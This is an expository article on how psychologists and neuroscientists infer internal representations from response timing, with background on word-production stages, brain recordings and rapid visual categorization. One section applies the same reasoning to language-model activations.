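# Inferring internal representations from behaviour and response timing in brains and artificial systems

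## Dennett and Kinsbourne's argument from a response to its cause

Psychologists infer much of what they claim about the mind from behaviour and its timing. For example, an experimenter shows a person a picture, records the answer and how long it took, and infers the internal states that produced both. An internal state is a representation if it carries information about something and the system uses it to guide behaviour. The representation's content is what it is about, such as a dog. Response time, which many psychologists call reaction time, is the time from the onset of the stimulus to the start of the response. Neuroscientists can check some of these inferences against brain recordings. Researchers who study artificial neural networks apply the same reasoning to systems whose internal states they can often read in full.

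The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne state the reasoning compactly in *Time and the observer* (1992), an article on consciousness. They proposed the Multiple Drafts model, in which many processes in the brain fix contents at different places and times and keep revising them, with no final version. They were arguing against what they named the Cartesian Theater, the idea that the brain has one place where everything a person perceives comes together and becomes conscious. To make this argument, they had to say what the timing of events in the brain does establish, and their answer starts from the principle that causes precede effects.

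### The "dog" passage and its two bounds

Dennett and Kinsbourne hold that the basic job of representation in the brain is to control behaviour in real time, so a representation can have a deadline. In their missile defence example, a message that gives the exact second of a launch stays accurate, but within a minute it may be useless for intercepting the missile. Someone writing memoirs can take as long as they like to work out what happened when. Any task has a window that opens when the information could first have arrived and closes when it could last have contributed to the behaviour.

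They then apply this to a subject who says "dog" in response to a visual stimulus. They argue that a process with the content dog clearly controlled the word. Carrying out an intention to speak takes on the order of 100 milliseconds (ms), so the content must have been present, in roughly the language areas of the brain, by 100 ms before the utterance. One can also work forward from the stimulus and estimate how soon the visual system could have computed dog from the light on the retina.

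If all times count from the onset of the picture, the two bounds are:

latest time = response time − execution time

earliest time = shortest time in which the visual system can extract the content

Execution time here means the time needed to turn a settled response into movement or sound. If *t* is the moment at which the content behind the word first became available, then

earliest time ≤ *t* ≤ latest time.

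Suppose a picture of a dog appears at 0 ms and the person begins saying the word at 600 ms. If execution takes 100 ms and the fastest possible visual extraction takes 150 ms, the latest time is 600 − 100 = 500 ms, and the content dog first became available between 150 and 500 ms. The response time cannot narrow this 350 ms window further. The person may have recognised the dog at 180 ms and found the word slowly, or recognised it at 400 ms and found the word quickly. Measured execution times come from picture-naming experiments, and the evidence for the 150 ms figure comes from experiments with photographs of animals.

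Both bounds should be calculated from the shortest plausible durations, not averages. Suppose the experimenter assumes that execution takes 100 ms when it really takes 200 ms. The content must have been there by 400 ms, so the stated limit of 500 ms is correct but looser than necessary. If the experimenter instead assumes 200 ms when the true figure is 100 ms, the stated limit of 400 ms is wrong, because a content that arrived at 450 ms could still have caused the word. Overestimating the extraction time similarly makes the earliest limit too late.

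A response that came sooner than the two durations added together would leave no window. With the illustrative figures, that would be any "dog" said before 250 ms. Dennett and Kinsbourne say that such a result would be truly anomalous, and that none has been found. An experimenter who saw one would first suspect that the subject had begun a guess before the picture appeared, or that the estimate of one of the durations was wrong.

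The latest time also applies to only one response. In *Escape from the Cartesian Theater*, their reply to commentators, Dennett and Kinsbourne cite work by the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod and his colleagues, who found that when a subject starts to react depends on whether the hand or the voice responds. A key press and a spoken word in response to the same picture therefore need separate calculations, and a content may be available to the hand before it is available to speech.

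The location in the passage, roughly the language areas, comes from what neurologists already know about the parts of the brain that speech requires, not from the timing. Timing alone would place the content somewhere on the route from eye to mouth. It also doesn't show whether the content was conscious at the time, as Dennett and Kinsbourne point out.

### Alternatives and control trials

Dennett and Kinsbourne note in a parenthesis that the inference holds only if the subject does not say "dog" to every stimulus or spend the day repeating the word. In either case the word would come from habit and give no evidence about the picture. Experimenters rule this out with control trials, mixing in pictures of other things in an unpredictable order, and perhaps some trials with no picture. If the subject says "dog" when there is a dog and other words when there is not, the word depends on the picture.

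How much one can then conclude depends on what the other pictures were. If the only alternatives are a dog and a car, a subject could answer perfectly using a content such as alive, furry or without wheels. A difference in outline or brightness might even be enough. The subject might have no internal state at that moment that distinguishes dogs from horses, and the experiment would not reveal this. Free naming is more demanding, particularly when the pictures include cats, foxes and wolves, because none of those simpler contents would lead the subject to say "dog" only in the right cases. Even so, a person who says "dog" to a spaniel may or may not have registered the breed.

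Dennett had met this difficulty long before, in his 1965 Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Mind and the Brain*. He imagined a scientist who can record the activity of a dog's brain while the dog looks at a steak, and who must choose an English word for the visual signal. "Food" is too coarse, since the dog is more interested in steak than in dog biscuits. "Meat" implies that the dog recognises part of a butchered animal, and "beefsteak" implies that it recognises which animal, but no behaviour of a dog could indicate either. The scientist could invent a language, Doggish, whose words match the dog's own distinctions, but would have to return to the neural facts to settle any dispute over a word. Dennett advised using English, keeping the ascribed message to a minimum, and drawing no further conclusions from the word's dictionary meaning. The same advice applies to the human subject, where "the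 content dog" is shorthand for whatever distinctions the trials have shown the subject to make.

A further complication is that the last signals before the muscles hardly need a content. In his thesis, Dennett also worked backwards through the production of speech. The last signals move the tongue and lips. Those before them organise single speech sounds, and earlier ones organise sequences of sounds. Earlier still there may be something like an instruction to apologise, which "Pardon", "Terribly sorry" and "Excuse me" would all satisfy. Speech errors fit this order. A stutter arises near the muscles, a spoonerism where the speaker puts sounds in sequence, and a wrong word further back.

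On this account, the state that exists 100 ms before someone says "dog" could be a plan to make a certain sound. It would represent a word, not an animal, and people have such states even when they read aloud in a language they do not understand. The argument still works when people name pictures. A terrier and a greyhound do not look much alike, and neither resembles the sound of the word, so some state between seeing the picture and speaking must have grouped them together. That state came before the plan for the sound, so 500 ms is a valid upper limit on when it arose, though probably a generous one.

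### The data-processing inequality

Part of the claim has an exact form in information theory. Let *S* be the stimulus, *X* the whole internal state of the subject at some moment after the stimulus has gone, and *R* the response. If the stimulus can affect the response only by way of *X*, the three form what mathematicians call a Markov chain, *S* → *X* → *R*. Someone who knew *X* completely could then predict *R* no better by also learning *S*. For any such chain the data-processing inequality holds:

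I(*S*; *R*) ≤ I(*S*; *X*)

The symbol I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In symbols, I(*S*; *R*) = H(*S*) − H(*S* | *R*), where H(*S*) is the uncertainty about the stimulus beforehand and H(*S* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the response. The proof takes a few lines. One can split the information that *X* and *R* together carry about *S* in two ways:

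I(*S*; *X*) + I(*S*; *R* | *X*) = I(*S*; *R*) + I(*S*; *X* | *R*)

The second term on the left is zero because *R* adds no information about *S* given *X*, and the last term on the right cannot be negative. So I(*S*; *X*) is at least as large as I(*S*; *R*), which means that once the stimulus has gone, the whole internal state carries at least as much information about it as the response does. The difference is the information about the stimulus that the state carries and the response leaves out. This holds even with random noise between state and response, provided the noise does not depend on the stimulus.

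If a subject names eight equally likely pictures without error, each response reduces the uncertainty about the picture from log₂ 8 = 3 bits to zero, so it carries 3 bits about the picture. The internal state must therefore have carried at least 3 bits. In the control trials, an errorless choice between dog and car carries 1 bit, and saying "dog" to everything carries 0.

The 3 bits are a lower bound because a response can lose information that the state had. If the subject is right nine times in ten, with the mistakes spread evenly over the other seven names, the response carries about 2.25 bits. If those mistakes are slips of the tongue, the state may still have carried all 3. With exactly eight fixed pictures, the state can carry at most 3 bits about which one appeared, but even correct responses can lose information when several pictures share a name. If each name covers four different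 photographs, there are 32 equally likely stimuli, and identifying one takes 5 bits. Correct naming still yields 3 bits, while the state may carry anything from 3 to 5, depending on how much the subject took in about the particular photograph.

The stimulus has to be gone because, while the picture stays on the screen, the response may depend on light that reached the eye after the moment in question. In that case the inequality is guaranteed only once new light can no longer change the word.

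This does not show where the 3 bits are, because *X* is the entire internal state, from the retina to the cells that drive the muscles. The bits may be in one area, in several at once, or in no single part. For example, two nerve cells can carry a bit jointly, by whether they agree or disagree, even though neither carries any of it alone.

A subject can also carry information about a picture without representing it as a dog. If the experimenter flashes one of the eight pictures for a few milliseconds, the 3 bits must already be inside the subject when the picture disappears, mostly as a pattern of activity in the retina, where nothing has yet sorted dogs from cars. The inequality is therefore more certain than Dennett and Kinsbourne's argument but also weaker, because it concerns which picture appeared, while their argument concerns what the subject took it to be.

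### What gives a state its content

In his 1965 thesis, Dennett held that a neural state gets its content from both the stimulus conditions that give rise to it and its effects on behaviour. In *An Overview of my Work in Philosophy* (2010), he calls content and consciousness the two main topics in the philosophy of mind, and his first book, *Content and Consciousness* (1969), is named after them.

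The steak example in the thesis shows how the ascription works. A dog refuses to fetch a steak that lies on thin ice. The scientist finds visual signals like those that earlier steaks had produced, and these set off salivation and the activity that normally comes before the dog approaches something. Other signals then block that activity, and the scientist traces them to a structure that developed when the dog once fell through ice. The scientist can reasonably interpret the visual signals as "there's a steak" and the blocking signals as an order to stop, but cannot reasonably conclude that the dog failed to notice the steak.

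Neither the causes of a brain state nor its effects are enough on their own to determine its content. Dennett considers a dog that has burned itself in a fire, which changes something in its brain. If that change never led the dog to avoid fires, there would be no reason to say that its brain stored the information that fire hurts, whatever caused the change. He adds in the 1969 book that the information must be useful to the system itself, given its needs, and not only to an outside observer. Researchers who record from brains and networks face the same issue. They call a content decodable if an observer can read it from the recorded activity, even if the system never uses it.

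On this view, content is not an additional ingredient in the brain. A neurologist with complete records could explain every nerve impulse in physical terms without mentioning steak. That explanation would leave out why the activity was appropriate to the dog's situation, and describing the activity's content is a short way of including that. The states are real events with definite times, and interpretation lies in choosing words for them. So "the content dog was present by 500 ms" can be a factual claim even though "dog" is only an approximate label.

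Realists about the mind object that this ties content too closely to behaviour. They hold that what a system thinks depends on how it works inside, and that two systems could behave alike while only one of them thinks. The philosopher Ned Block's well-known example is a machine that can hold any conversation by looking up each reply in a giant table. Brian McLaughlin and John O'Leary-Hawthorne also argued against Dennett that internal activity and structure matter.

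Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, replied that an internal difference matters to psychology only if it would make a difference to behaviour. He imagines two people, Tweedledum and Tweedledee, who laugh at the same jokes although their brains use potassium in slightly different ways. Nobody would say that they therefore have different beliefs. In a second case, one of them recognises faces by checking off features and the other by a global match. This difference is psychological if an experiment could show that one can recognise faces the other cannot; otherwise it is an interesting piece of physiology. Dennett also points out that someone had to work out all the apt replies in the stored table in advance. He compares this to Oscar Wilde, whose witticisms would still have been his own if he had lain awake composing and memorising them for later use.

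Dennett's position allows evidence from inside the head. He grants that a head full of sawdust could not sustain beliefs, and he applies the same theory of content to parts of the brain as to whole persons. In his example, a woman named Eve reports that she suddenly realised she was not alone in the house. One could test her report against a video and her heart rate. One could also search a record of her brain activity for an event whose causes and effects justify giving it a content like "Who's there?"

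The dispute doesn't matter much for the timing argument, because Dennett and his critics can agree that some internal state made the word depend on the picture, and that it did so by a certain time. The realist objection is stronger when the question is how the system did this, because two different mechanisms can produce the same responses with the same response times, which psychologists call mimicry. Dennett may classify the difference between the mechanisms as physiology, but a scientist who wants to know how people recognise faces will still have to look inside the brain to find it.

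### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model is a neural network that continues a text. Software first splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The network then processes these numbers in a fixed sequence of steps called layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called its activations, from those the previous layer produced. At each position in the text, a layer can also use activations from earlier positions, so a word near the start of a sentence can influence the choice of a word at the end. The model uses the last layer's activations at the final position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program selects one token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again to get the next.

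Suppose the text is "The animal that barks is a" and the model continues with "dog". One can reason backwards from this answer as before, provided the model does not write "dog" after everything. An experimenter can check this with sentences about animals that miaow or neigh. The data-processing inequality also holds. Let *X* be the activations of one complete layer, at every position in the text. Later layers have no other access to the text's content, so *X* must carry at least as much information about it as the answer does. The activations at a single position need not, because a later layer may still get information from other positions. Someone with access to the network can record *X* in full. They can also intervene, which means changing an internal state on purpose to see whether the response changes as predicted.

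Response timing is less informative for language models than for people. An ordinary language model applies the same number of layers to every token. That number is fixed before training, each layer has its own learned parameters, and the network has no mechanism for stopping once it has an answer. If a model has 40 layers, then "dog" in the sentence above passes through all 40, and so does the first digit of a difficult multiplication. Some designs let a network stop early on easy tokens, but they are exceptions. The delay before a single token therefore depends far more on the length of the text, the hardware and the number of other users than on the difficulty of the question.

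The order of the layers can partly replace clock time. A content that shaped the answer must be present in the activations by the last layer, and an investigator can look for the first layer where it appears. A harder question gets more computation only if the model writes more tokens before it answers, since each new token requires another pass through all the layers.

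## Naming a picture and the latest time the word was ready

Psychologists use a picture-naming task that is very close to the "dog" example. Participants see drawings of familiar objects one at a time and name each as quickly as possible, while a microphone detects when they start speaking. The psycholinguists Willem Levelt, Peter Indefrey and their colleagues used such experiments to divide the time between picture and speech into stages. We can use their estimates to compare the latest time the content "dog" could have arrived with the time it probably did.

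In *The spatial and temporal signatures of word production components*, Indefrey and Levelt (2004) took 600 ms as the typical time to name a picture, based on three experiments with averages of 567, 591 and 680 ms. Participants saw the same pictures repeatedly, and people are often much slower the first time they name a picture.

### Five stages in 600 milliseconds

In Levelt's theory, a speaker first recognises the object and settles on a concept to express. Most people shown a picture of a dog choose "dog", though they could say "animal". The speaker then selects the word's lemma, an entry in memory that holds its grammar but not its sound. The grammar includes the word's class and, in German or French, its gender. Next the speaker retrieves the word's speech sounds, arranges them into syllables, and converts the syllables into instructions for the mouth. Indefrey and Levelt estimated how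 long each stage takes, and Indefrey (2011) revised the estimates in *Spatiotemporal signatures of word production* after reviewing newer studies.

| Stage | Duration, 2004 (ms) | Start, 2004 (ms) | Start, 2011 (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the object and choosing a concept | 175 | 0 | 0 |
| Selecting the word | 75 | 175 | 200 |
| Retrieving its sounds | 80 | 250 | 275 |
| Forming syllables | 125 | 330 | 355 |
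| Preparing articulation | 145 | 455 | 455 |
| Start of the voice | – | 600 | 600 |

Indefrey and Levelt could not observe the stages directly, so they estimated these figures from several kinds of experiment. The 175 ms estimate came partly from a task in which participants read a word such as "sheep", saw a picture, and pressed a button if the two matched. They pressed it after 439 ms on average. In another experiment, the brain's electrical response to animals diverged from its response to other pictures at about 150 ms, and the press followed at 445 ms, so preparing and making the press took about 300 ms. If it took as long in the matching task, participants had recognised the picture within about 150 ms. This is the same latest-time calculation, but it uses a button press instead of speech and takes the execution time from a different task. A further experiment gave an upper limit of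 206 ms, and Indefrey and Levelt chose the middle of a range from 150 to 200 ms.

To estimate how long word selection takes, Indefrey and Levelt used a task that combined two decisions. German speakers decided whether to respond based on an object's weight, and which hand to use based on the gender of its name. In another version, gender determined whether to respond and weight determined the hand. An electrical response linked to holding back a movement peaked at 477 ms when the decision to respond depended on weight, and at 550 ms when it depended on gender. This 73 ms difference is an upper limit on the time from concept to lemma, because gender may become available only after the speaker has selected the lemma. Mathematical models of naming times gave estimates of 100 to 150 ms. Indefrey and Levelt took the midpoint of the full range from 0 to 150 ms.

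A similar task showed that a word's first sound becomes available about 40 ms after its gender, which led them to allow 80 ms for retrieving the sounds. Forming syllables takes about 25 ms per speech sound, or 125 ms for a word of five sounds. "Dog" has three, so the same rate gives 75 ms. The last 145 ms is what remains of the 600, so any error in the other figures changes it too.

In his revision, Indefrey moved the start of word selection to 200 ms, the median time by which the brain had distinguished animals or living things from other objects in five studies. He also shortened the syllable estimate to 20 ms per sound. The evidence on how long it takes to retrieve a word's sounds was less consistent. In five studies that timed brain responses to a name's first sound, the median was 390 ms, which would make retrieval 115 ms long. The delay between decisions about meaning and decisions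 about sound implied only 35 ms. Indefrey kept the estimate at 80 ms, which he considered reasonable.

On these estimates, a speaker starts to select the word about 400 ms before saying it. With an execution time of 100 ms, Dennett and Kinsbourne's calculation gives a latest time of 500 ms. This limit is correct but about 300 ms later than necessary, and by then the speaker would already be preparing to articulate. However, the 200 ms estimate only concerns whether the picture shows an animal, and Indefrey acknowledged that the information needed to choose "dog" over the names of other animals may come later.

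### Picture-word interference

Naming times can also give evidence of contents that the speaker never reports. In a picture-word interference experiment, participants name a picture while trying to ignore a word printed on it or played through headphones. They name a dog more slowly when the word is "cat" than when it is "chair". *What did we learn from forty years of research on semantic interference?* (Bürki, Elbuy and colleagues, 2020) combines up to 105 experiments and estimates the difference at 21 ms, with a 95% credible interval of 18 to 24 ms. That is 3.5% of a 600 ms naming time, so experimenters must average over many trials to detect it.

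Neither "cat" nor "chair" correctly names the pictured dog, and neither printed word looks like a dog. If "cat" causes the longer delay because of its meaning, the participant must have registered something about the picture's meaning. A state that carried only the picture's outline, or only the sound of "dog", would not explain the difference. The participant may have registered only that the picture showed an animal, since that would be enough to make "cat" more closely related than "chair".

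Experimenters can also learn about the order of events by changing when the distracting word arrives. *Riding the lexical speedway* (Strijkers and Costa, 2011) describes a 1990 experiment with spoken distractors. Words with a related meaning slowed naming when they began 150 ms before the picture, but not when they began with it or 150 ms after it. Words with a similar sound, such as "doll" for a dog, had no effect when they began before the picture, but sped up naming at both later times. This suggests that speakers process a word's meaning before its sound. The results don't show exactly when either happens, because hearing and understanding the distractor also takes time.

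Psychologists disagree about what causes the 21 ms delay. Indefrey and Levelt favour a model in which words compete. Seeing a dog partly activates the names of related things, including "cat", and the printed word activates "cat" further. The speaker takes longer to select "dog" when a rival is strongly active. "Chair" is a weaker rival because only the printed word activates it.

*Semantic gradients in picture-word interference tasks* describes challenges to this view from the psychologist Bradford Mahon and others, who hold that speakers select words without competition. According to their response-exclusion hypothesis, reading a word automatically prepares it for speech, and the speaker must discard it before naming the picture. "Cat" takes longer to discard because, as the name of an animal, it is closer to a suitable answer. The delay would then arise just before articulation, after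 the speaker had selected "dog".

Experiments in which participants cannot consciously see the distractor fit response exclusion better than competition. According to *Processing different kinds of semantic relations in picture-word interference*, Finkbeiner and Caramazza found that clearly visible related words slowed naming by 32 ms, while masked ones sped it up by 32 ms. A Dutch replication found 15 ms of slowing with visible words and 12 ms of speeding with masked ones. If a masked word never becomes ready for speech, the speaker has nothing to discard, and only the benefit of having processed a related meaning remains. A competition theory needs a further assumption to explain why the masked word stops competing. In support of competition, Indefrey cites an experiment in which related distractors lengthened naming times and changed the brain's electrical response between about 200 and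 250 ms, when speakers should be selecting a word.

Under either explanation, the speaker has registered some of the picture's meaning. The explanations differ in which stage they assign the 21 ms to, and therefore in whether the effect can help show when the speaker selects the word.

Indefrey also describes an experiment that tested when the sounds of an unspoken name become available. Participants had to name two objects, but on some trials a written word replaced the first object after 150 or 350 ms, and they had to say that word instead. After a picture of a bed, they were quicker to say "bell", but only if the bed had been visible for 350 ms. Indefrey concludes that the first sounds of "bed" were available by 350 ms but not by 150 ms. The 350 ms figure is less certain than the 150 ms figure, because participants could have kept retrieving the name briefly after the picture disappeared.

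### From the first movement to the sound

Dennett and Kinsbourne allowed 100 ms for carrying out an intention to speak. Researchers can measure part of this interval by attaching sensors to the tongue and lips. In an experiment with made-up words, movement began an average of 199 ms before the sound, and the lag varied by up to 63 ms with the structure of the word. The nerve signals to the muscles must come even earlier. If the same lag applies when someone names a picture of a dog at 600 ms, the latest time the word was ready moves from 500 to about 400 ms.

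The 100 ms figure still works as a cautious minimum, because the lag may be much shorter than average on some trials. The first movement also does not require the whole word. To begin "dog", the speaker raises the tip of the tongue to the ridge behind the upper teeth, as they would for "doll" or "desk". Indefrey and Levelt report that people can start a word of several syllables before preparing all of it, and that how much they prepare depends partly on strategy. The 400 ms limit therefore applies to the first sound and to whatever information led the speaker to choose it.

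Some of the lag arises because certain consonants begin with silence. To make a plosive, such as *p*, *t* or *d*, the speaker blocks the flow of air and then releases it, making little or no sound before the release. A microphone cannot detect this part of the response, so the measured response time includes it.

Recording equipment can add a further delay. Many laboratories have used a voice key, a device that triggers when the sound passes a set level. Kessler, Treiman and Mullennix (2002), in *Phonetic biases in voice key response time measurements*, analysed four large studies of people reading one-syllable English words aloud. Response times varied with the word's first sound, even after allowing for nine other factors, including the word's frequency and length. Voice keys detected consonants later if speakers made them without vibrating the vocal folds, at the back of the mouth, or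 by obstructing the air. With a word such as "spoon", a voice key can miss the first two sounds. *The delayed trigger voice key* describes a device that also requires the sound to last for a minimum time. Its timings were closer than a simple voice key's to those researchers measured by inspecting the sound wave.

A late trigger makes the measured response time too long, so the estimated latest time is later than it needs to be, but it is still a valid limit. Late triggers are a bigger problem when comparing different words, because a lag that varies by tens of milliseconds could hide a 21 ms effect or create a false one. Picture-word interference largely avoids this problem because the participant says "dog" in both conditions and only the distractor changes.

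### Recordings from inside the brain

Imaging studies connect the stages with different regions, mostly in the left half of the brain. Indefrey and Levelt associate selecting a word with the middle part of the middle temporal gyrus, retrieving its sounds with Wernicke's area, and forming syllables with the lower frontal lobe. Dennett and Kinsbourne placed the content behind "dog" in these same language areas, but the regions appear to do different things at different times. Most methods lack precision in either time or place, and speech movements interfere with the measurements. *Intra-Cranial Recordings of Brain Activity During Language Production* (Llorens, Trébuchon and colleagues, 2011) therefore reviews recordings from electrodes inside the skull.

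In *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans*, Khanna, Muñoz and colleagues (2024) recorded 272 neurons in five patients who were awake during brain surgery. The neurons were in the left posterior middle frontal gyrus, which surgeons had to pass through to implant electrodes for deep brain stimulation. The patients produced 4,263 words. In the 500 ms before a word, the activity of 127 neurons (46.7%) varied with the speech sounds in it.

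The researchers trained a decoder, a program that predicts a word's properties from the neurons' activity, and tested it on words that were not in its training data. It scored 0.75 for the sounds of the coming word, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its accuracy peaked about 405 ms before speech for prefixes and suffixes, about 195 ms before for individual sounds, and about 70 ms before for syllables. The syllable timing is uncertain, with a standard error of 62 ms.

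This order matches Levelt's theory, in which the speaker retrieves the parts of a word and its sounds before arranging them into syllables. The times match less well, because in Indefrey's scheme speakers form syllables between 245 and 145 ms before the voice starts, earlier than the 70 ms peak. But the peak marks when the information was easiest to read, not when it first arrived. The patients were also producing varied natural speech, whereas Indefrey's scheme describes naming familiar pictures. Khanna and colleagues did not test how speakers retrieve meanings, so their recordings give times for the parts of a spoken word but not for the content dog.

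Their control experiment makes it unlikely that the neurons were simply responding to the sound of speech. Three of the patients also listened to words, and the neurons selective for the sounds they heard were largely different from the neurons selective for the sounds they were planning to say. The neurons selective for heard sounds gave no information about the planned sounds.

Krasa, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words*, asked how much of a word a speaker has planned before starting it. Their two participants had electrodes in speech areas of the brain and speech impaired by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The participants heard nonsense words of five sounds, waited for a signal, and then tried to repeat them. In some areas, all three consonants of a word could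 be decoded from brain activity before the signal. For sequences of more than one word, the activity mostly represented the first word.

Part of the code was simple. Krasa and colleagues could approximate the activity for a whole word by adding a separate pattern for each consonant in its position:

activity ≈ pattern(first consonant) + pattern(second consonant) + pattern(third consonant)

With four possible consonants in each of three positions, a model with one pattern for each consonant in each position needs 12 patterns, while one with a separate pattern for every sequence needs 4³ = 64. In one area, the 12-pattern model explained 56.8% of the variation between averaged conditions, but only 13.3% on single trials. The plan therefore need not be a stored copy of a familiar word, and it can exist without any meaning. However, the participants had just heard each word, and the patterns for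 sounds were similar during listening, waiting and attempted speech, so some of the activity could be a memory of the sound. The wait also gave participants extra time, so the experiment cannot show how quickly a plan forms in ordinary naming.

*Decoding words during sentence production* (2025) used electrodes on the surface of the brain to identify whole words. The researchers trained decoders on picture naming, at 20 points in time and in seven regions, and then applied them to lists and sentences. In lists and ordinary active sentences, the decoders detected the words in the order people said them. The same patterns therefore seem to accompany a word in different tasks, but identifying the word does not show whether a pattern carries its meaning, grammar or sound.

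Decoding also doesn't show whether the speaker uses the information. Researchers can test this by using magnetic pulses through the skull to disturb a region at a chosen moment. In *Validity of chronometric TMS for probing the time-course of word production*, pulses to the inferior frontal gyrus about 450 to 500 ms after the picture appeared affected the naming of one-syllable words. The standard analysis showed no effect for two-syllable words. In Indefrey's scheme, speakers form syllables in this region between about 355 and 455 ms, and earlier stimulation studies had found effects in several windows between 200 and 450 ms. These results support the view that the region contributes to naming, but the timing is not yet settled.

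### Successive stages or early parallel activation

Strijkers and Costa argued that the evidence for the stages in the table does not establish that speakers finish each one before starting the next. Much of that evidence comes from people pressing buttons in response to pictures, not from people speaking. The mathematical models behind some of the word-selection estimates also assumed separate stages, so their good fit to naming times cannot rule out a cascade, in which activity spreads to the next stage before the current one is complete. A cascade could mimic separate stages by producing the same naming times.

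They also discuss experiments in which participants made two judgements, one about an animal and one about the sound of its name. The judgement about the animal was either easy or difficult. The difficult one, whether the animal was a herbivore or an omnivore, did not delay the brain's preparation of the response about the sound, so people were apparently retrieving the sound while still working out what the animal eats. Indefrey accepts this result but points out that a speaker hardly needs to know an animal's diet to name it. He also warns that the separate time windows in his table do not imply strictly successive stages.

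Strijkers and Costa agree with Indefrey and Levelt that access to words begins within 200 ms. They think nobody has a reliable estimate of how long selection then takes.

Later work has found signs of a word's sound much earlier than the stage estimates allow. *Early Parallel Activation of Semantics and Phonology in Picture Naming* measured the brain's magnetic fields while people named pictures, and found that activity varied with both the meaning and the form of the name at about 150 ms. In *The Same Ultra-Rapid Parallel Brain Dynamics Underpin the Production and Perception*, Fairs, Michelas, Strijkers and colleagues (2021) found both kinds of effect as early as 75 ms, in naming and in listening.

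These results are hard to reconcile with the view that speakers start to retrieve a word's sounds only at 275 ms. However, brain activity that varies with the form of a name may not be enough for the speaker to say the name. The 75 ms result also comes before 150 ms, when the brain's response distinguished animals from other pictures in the experiment that Indefrey and Levelt used. One would have to explain how people access a word before there is a detectable sign that they know what kind of thing they are looking at. A parallel theory must also account for the remaining 450 ms before speech.

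A cascade could produce weak early activity for both meaning and sound, followed by later selection of each. The sequence that Khanna and colleagues found is also compatible with a cascade, because overlapping processes can peak at different times. The latest time by which the word's content was ready is the same on all these accounts.

### A hand and a voice responding to the same event

Each response to an event has its own latest time, so one event can have several latest times. In *Temporal dissociation of motor responses and subjective awareness*, Castiello, Paulignan and Jeannerod (1991) asked people to reach for an object and grasp it. On some trials the object suddenly moved just as the hand started moving. Participants had to correct their reach, and also say "Tah!" when they became aware that the object had moved.

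On these trials, the hand reached peak acceleration at 107 ms, compared with 120 ms when the object stayed still. The researchers took this earlier peak as the start of the correction. Participants spoke 420 ms after the displacement, more than 300 ms after the peak. In control experiments where participants only reached or only spoke, the timing of each response was the same, so interference between the two tasks cannot explain the delay.

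Jeannerod and his colleagues concluded that people generate the two responses independently. They argued that if "Tah!" did signal awareness, neural activity must continue for a significant and measurable time before it gives rise to conscious experience.

In *Escape from the Cartesian Theater*, Dennett and Kinsbourne welcomed the difference as evidence against a single place in the brain where decisions happen, but doubted that it separated an unconscious response from a conscious one. A hand that is already moving towards an object needs little reprogramming when the object shifts, because the object's new position specifies where the hand should go. Psychologists call this high stimulus-response compatibility. "Tah!" has no natural connection with a moving object, so the participant must follow an arbitrary rule. Dennett and Kinsbourne suggested that the voice might have been far quicker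 if participants had been imitating a sound that sometimes changed slightly, and had signalled the change with an arbitrary hand movement. The control experiments do not rule this out, because "Tah!" is just as arbitrary when the participant is not reaching.

Part of the gap may also come from comparing a movement with a sound. The *t* in "Tah!" is a plosive, so the tongue has to move before the microphone can pick anything up. If the lag was close to the 199 ms measured for made-up words, the mouth began to move at about 220 ms, and the gap between hand and mouth was about 115 ms instead of 313 ms. Compatibility, slower awareness or both could account for the rest. Dennett and Kinsbourne also held that nothing could show whether the vocal response came before, during or after awareness of the displacement, and that there was no further fact to discover.

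## Spotting an animal in a photograph and the earliest time it was recognised

People spend most of the 600 ms it takes to name a picture finding the word and preparing to say it, so naming times don't show how soon they can recognise what is in the picture. To estimate the earliest recognition time, researchers ask a simpler question, such as whether a photograph contains an animal, and accept a simpler response.

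Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, flashed photographs that participants had not seen before, each for 20 ms. Participants made a hand response if there was an animal and otherwise did nothing (a go/no-go task). They were right about 94% of the time and typically responded after about 445 ms. Indefrey and Levelt used the 150 ms figure from this experiment in their timetable for naming.

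Recognising an animal in a photograph flashed for 20 ms takes longer than the flash itself. VanRullen (2011), in *Four common conceptual fallacies in mapping the time course of recognition*, compares the visual system to a car factory, which can finish a car every minute although each car takes far longer to build. People can detect a face in a stream of up to 72 images per second, or one every 14 ms, but recognition must take longer than 14 ms because the signal needs more time than that to leave the eye.

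The 445 ms overestimates the time needed for visual processing, since it includes deciding and moving the hand. Thorpe and his colleagues therefore recorded electrical potentials from the scalp. A single trial is too noisy to interpret, so they averaged the trials with animals and the trials without. The two averages began to differ about 150 ms after the photograph appeared, when the potential at the front of the head became more negative on the trials without animals. The brain must have distinguished the two kinds of photograph by then, so they concluded that the visual processing for the task can take less than 150 ms.

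Practice does not seem to shorten this processing. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001) trained participants on a set of photographs for three weeks. Participants then categorised new scenes as fast as the familiar ones.

### The case for one-way processing

Thorpe and his colleagues took the speed as evidence that the first stage of recognition is mainly feed-forward, meaning that signals pass from the eye to higher visual areas without relying on feedback. VanRullen (2007), in *The power of the feed-forward sweep*, notes that up to ten connections between nerve cells separate the retina from the areas of the temporal lobe where cells respond to particular objects. In monkeys those cells start firing at around 100 ms, which leaves 10 to 20 ms for each stage. Most cells can fire only once in that time, so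 there is little time for repeated exchanges between areas.

VanRullen and his colleagues built a four-layer computer model to test whether one pass could be enough. Each model cell fired at most once, and the order of firing carried the information. The model detected faces in ordinary photographs with few false alarms. This makes recognition in a single one-way pass plausible, but the researchers set the model's connections by hand, and a brain could still do the task in another way.

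A more direct test uses a mask, a second image that appears soon after the first and makes the first hard to see. If the earliest responses depend on a single forward pass, the mask should not affect them, because its signals stay behind those of the first image. In *Visual selective behavior can be triggered by a feed-forward process*, VanRullen and Koch (2003) measured response times to masked natural scenes. When the mask followed the scene by 30 ms, it had essentially no effect on the first 30 ms of correct responses.

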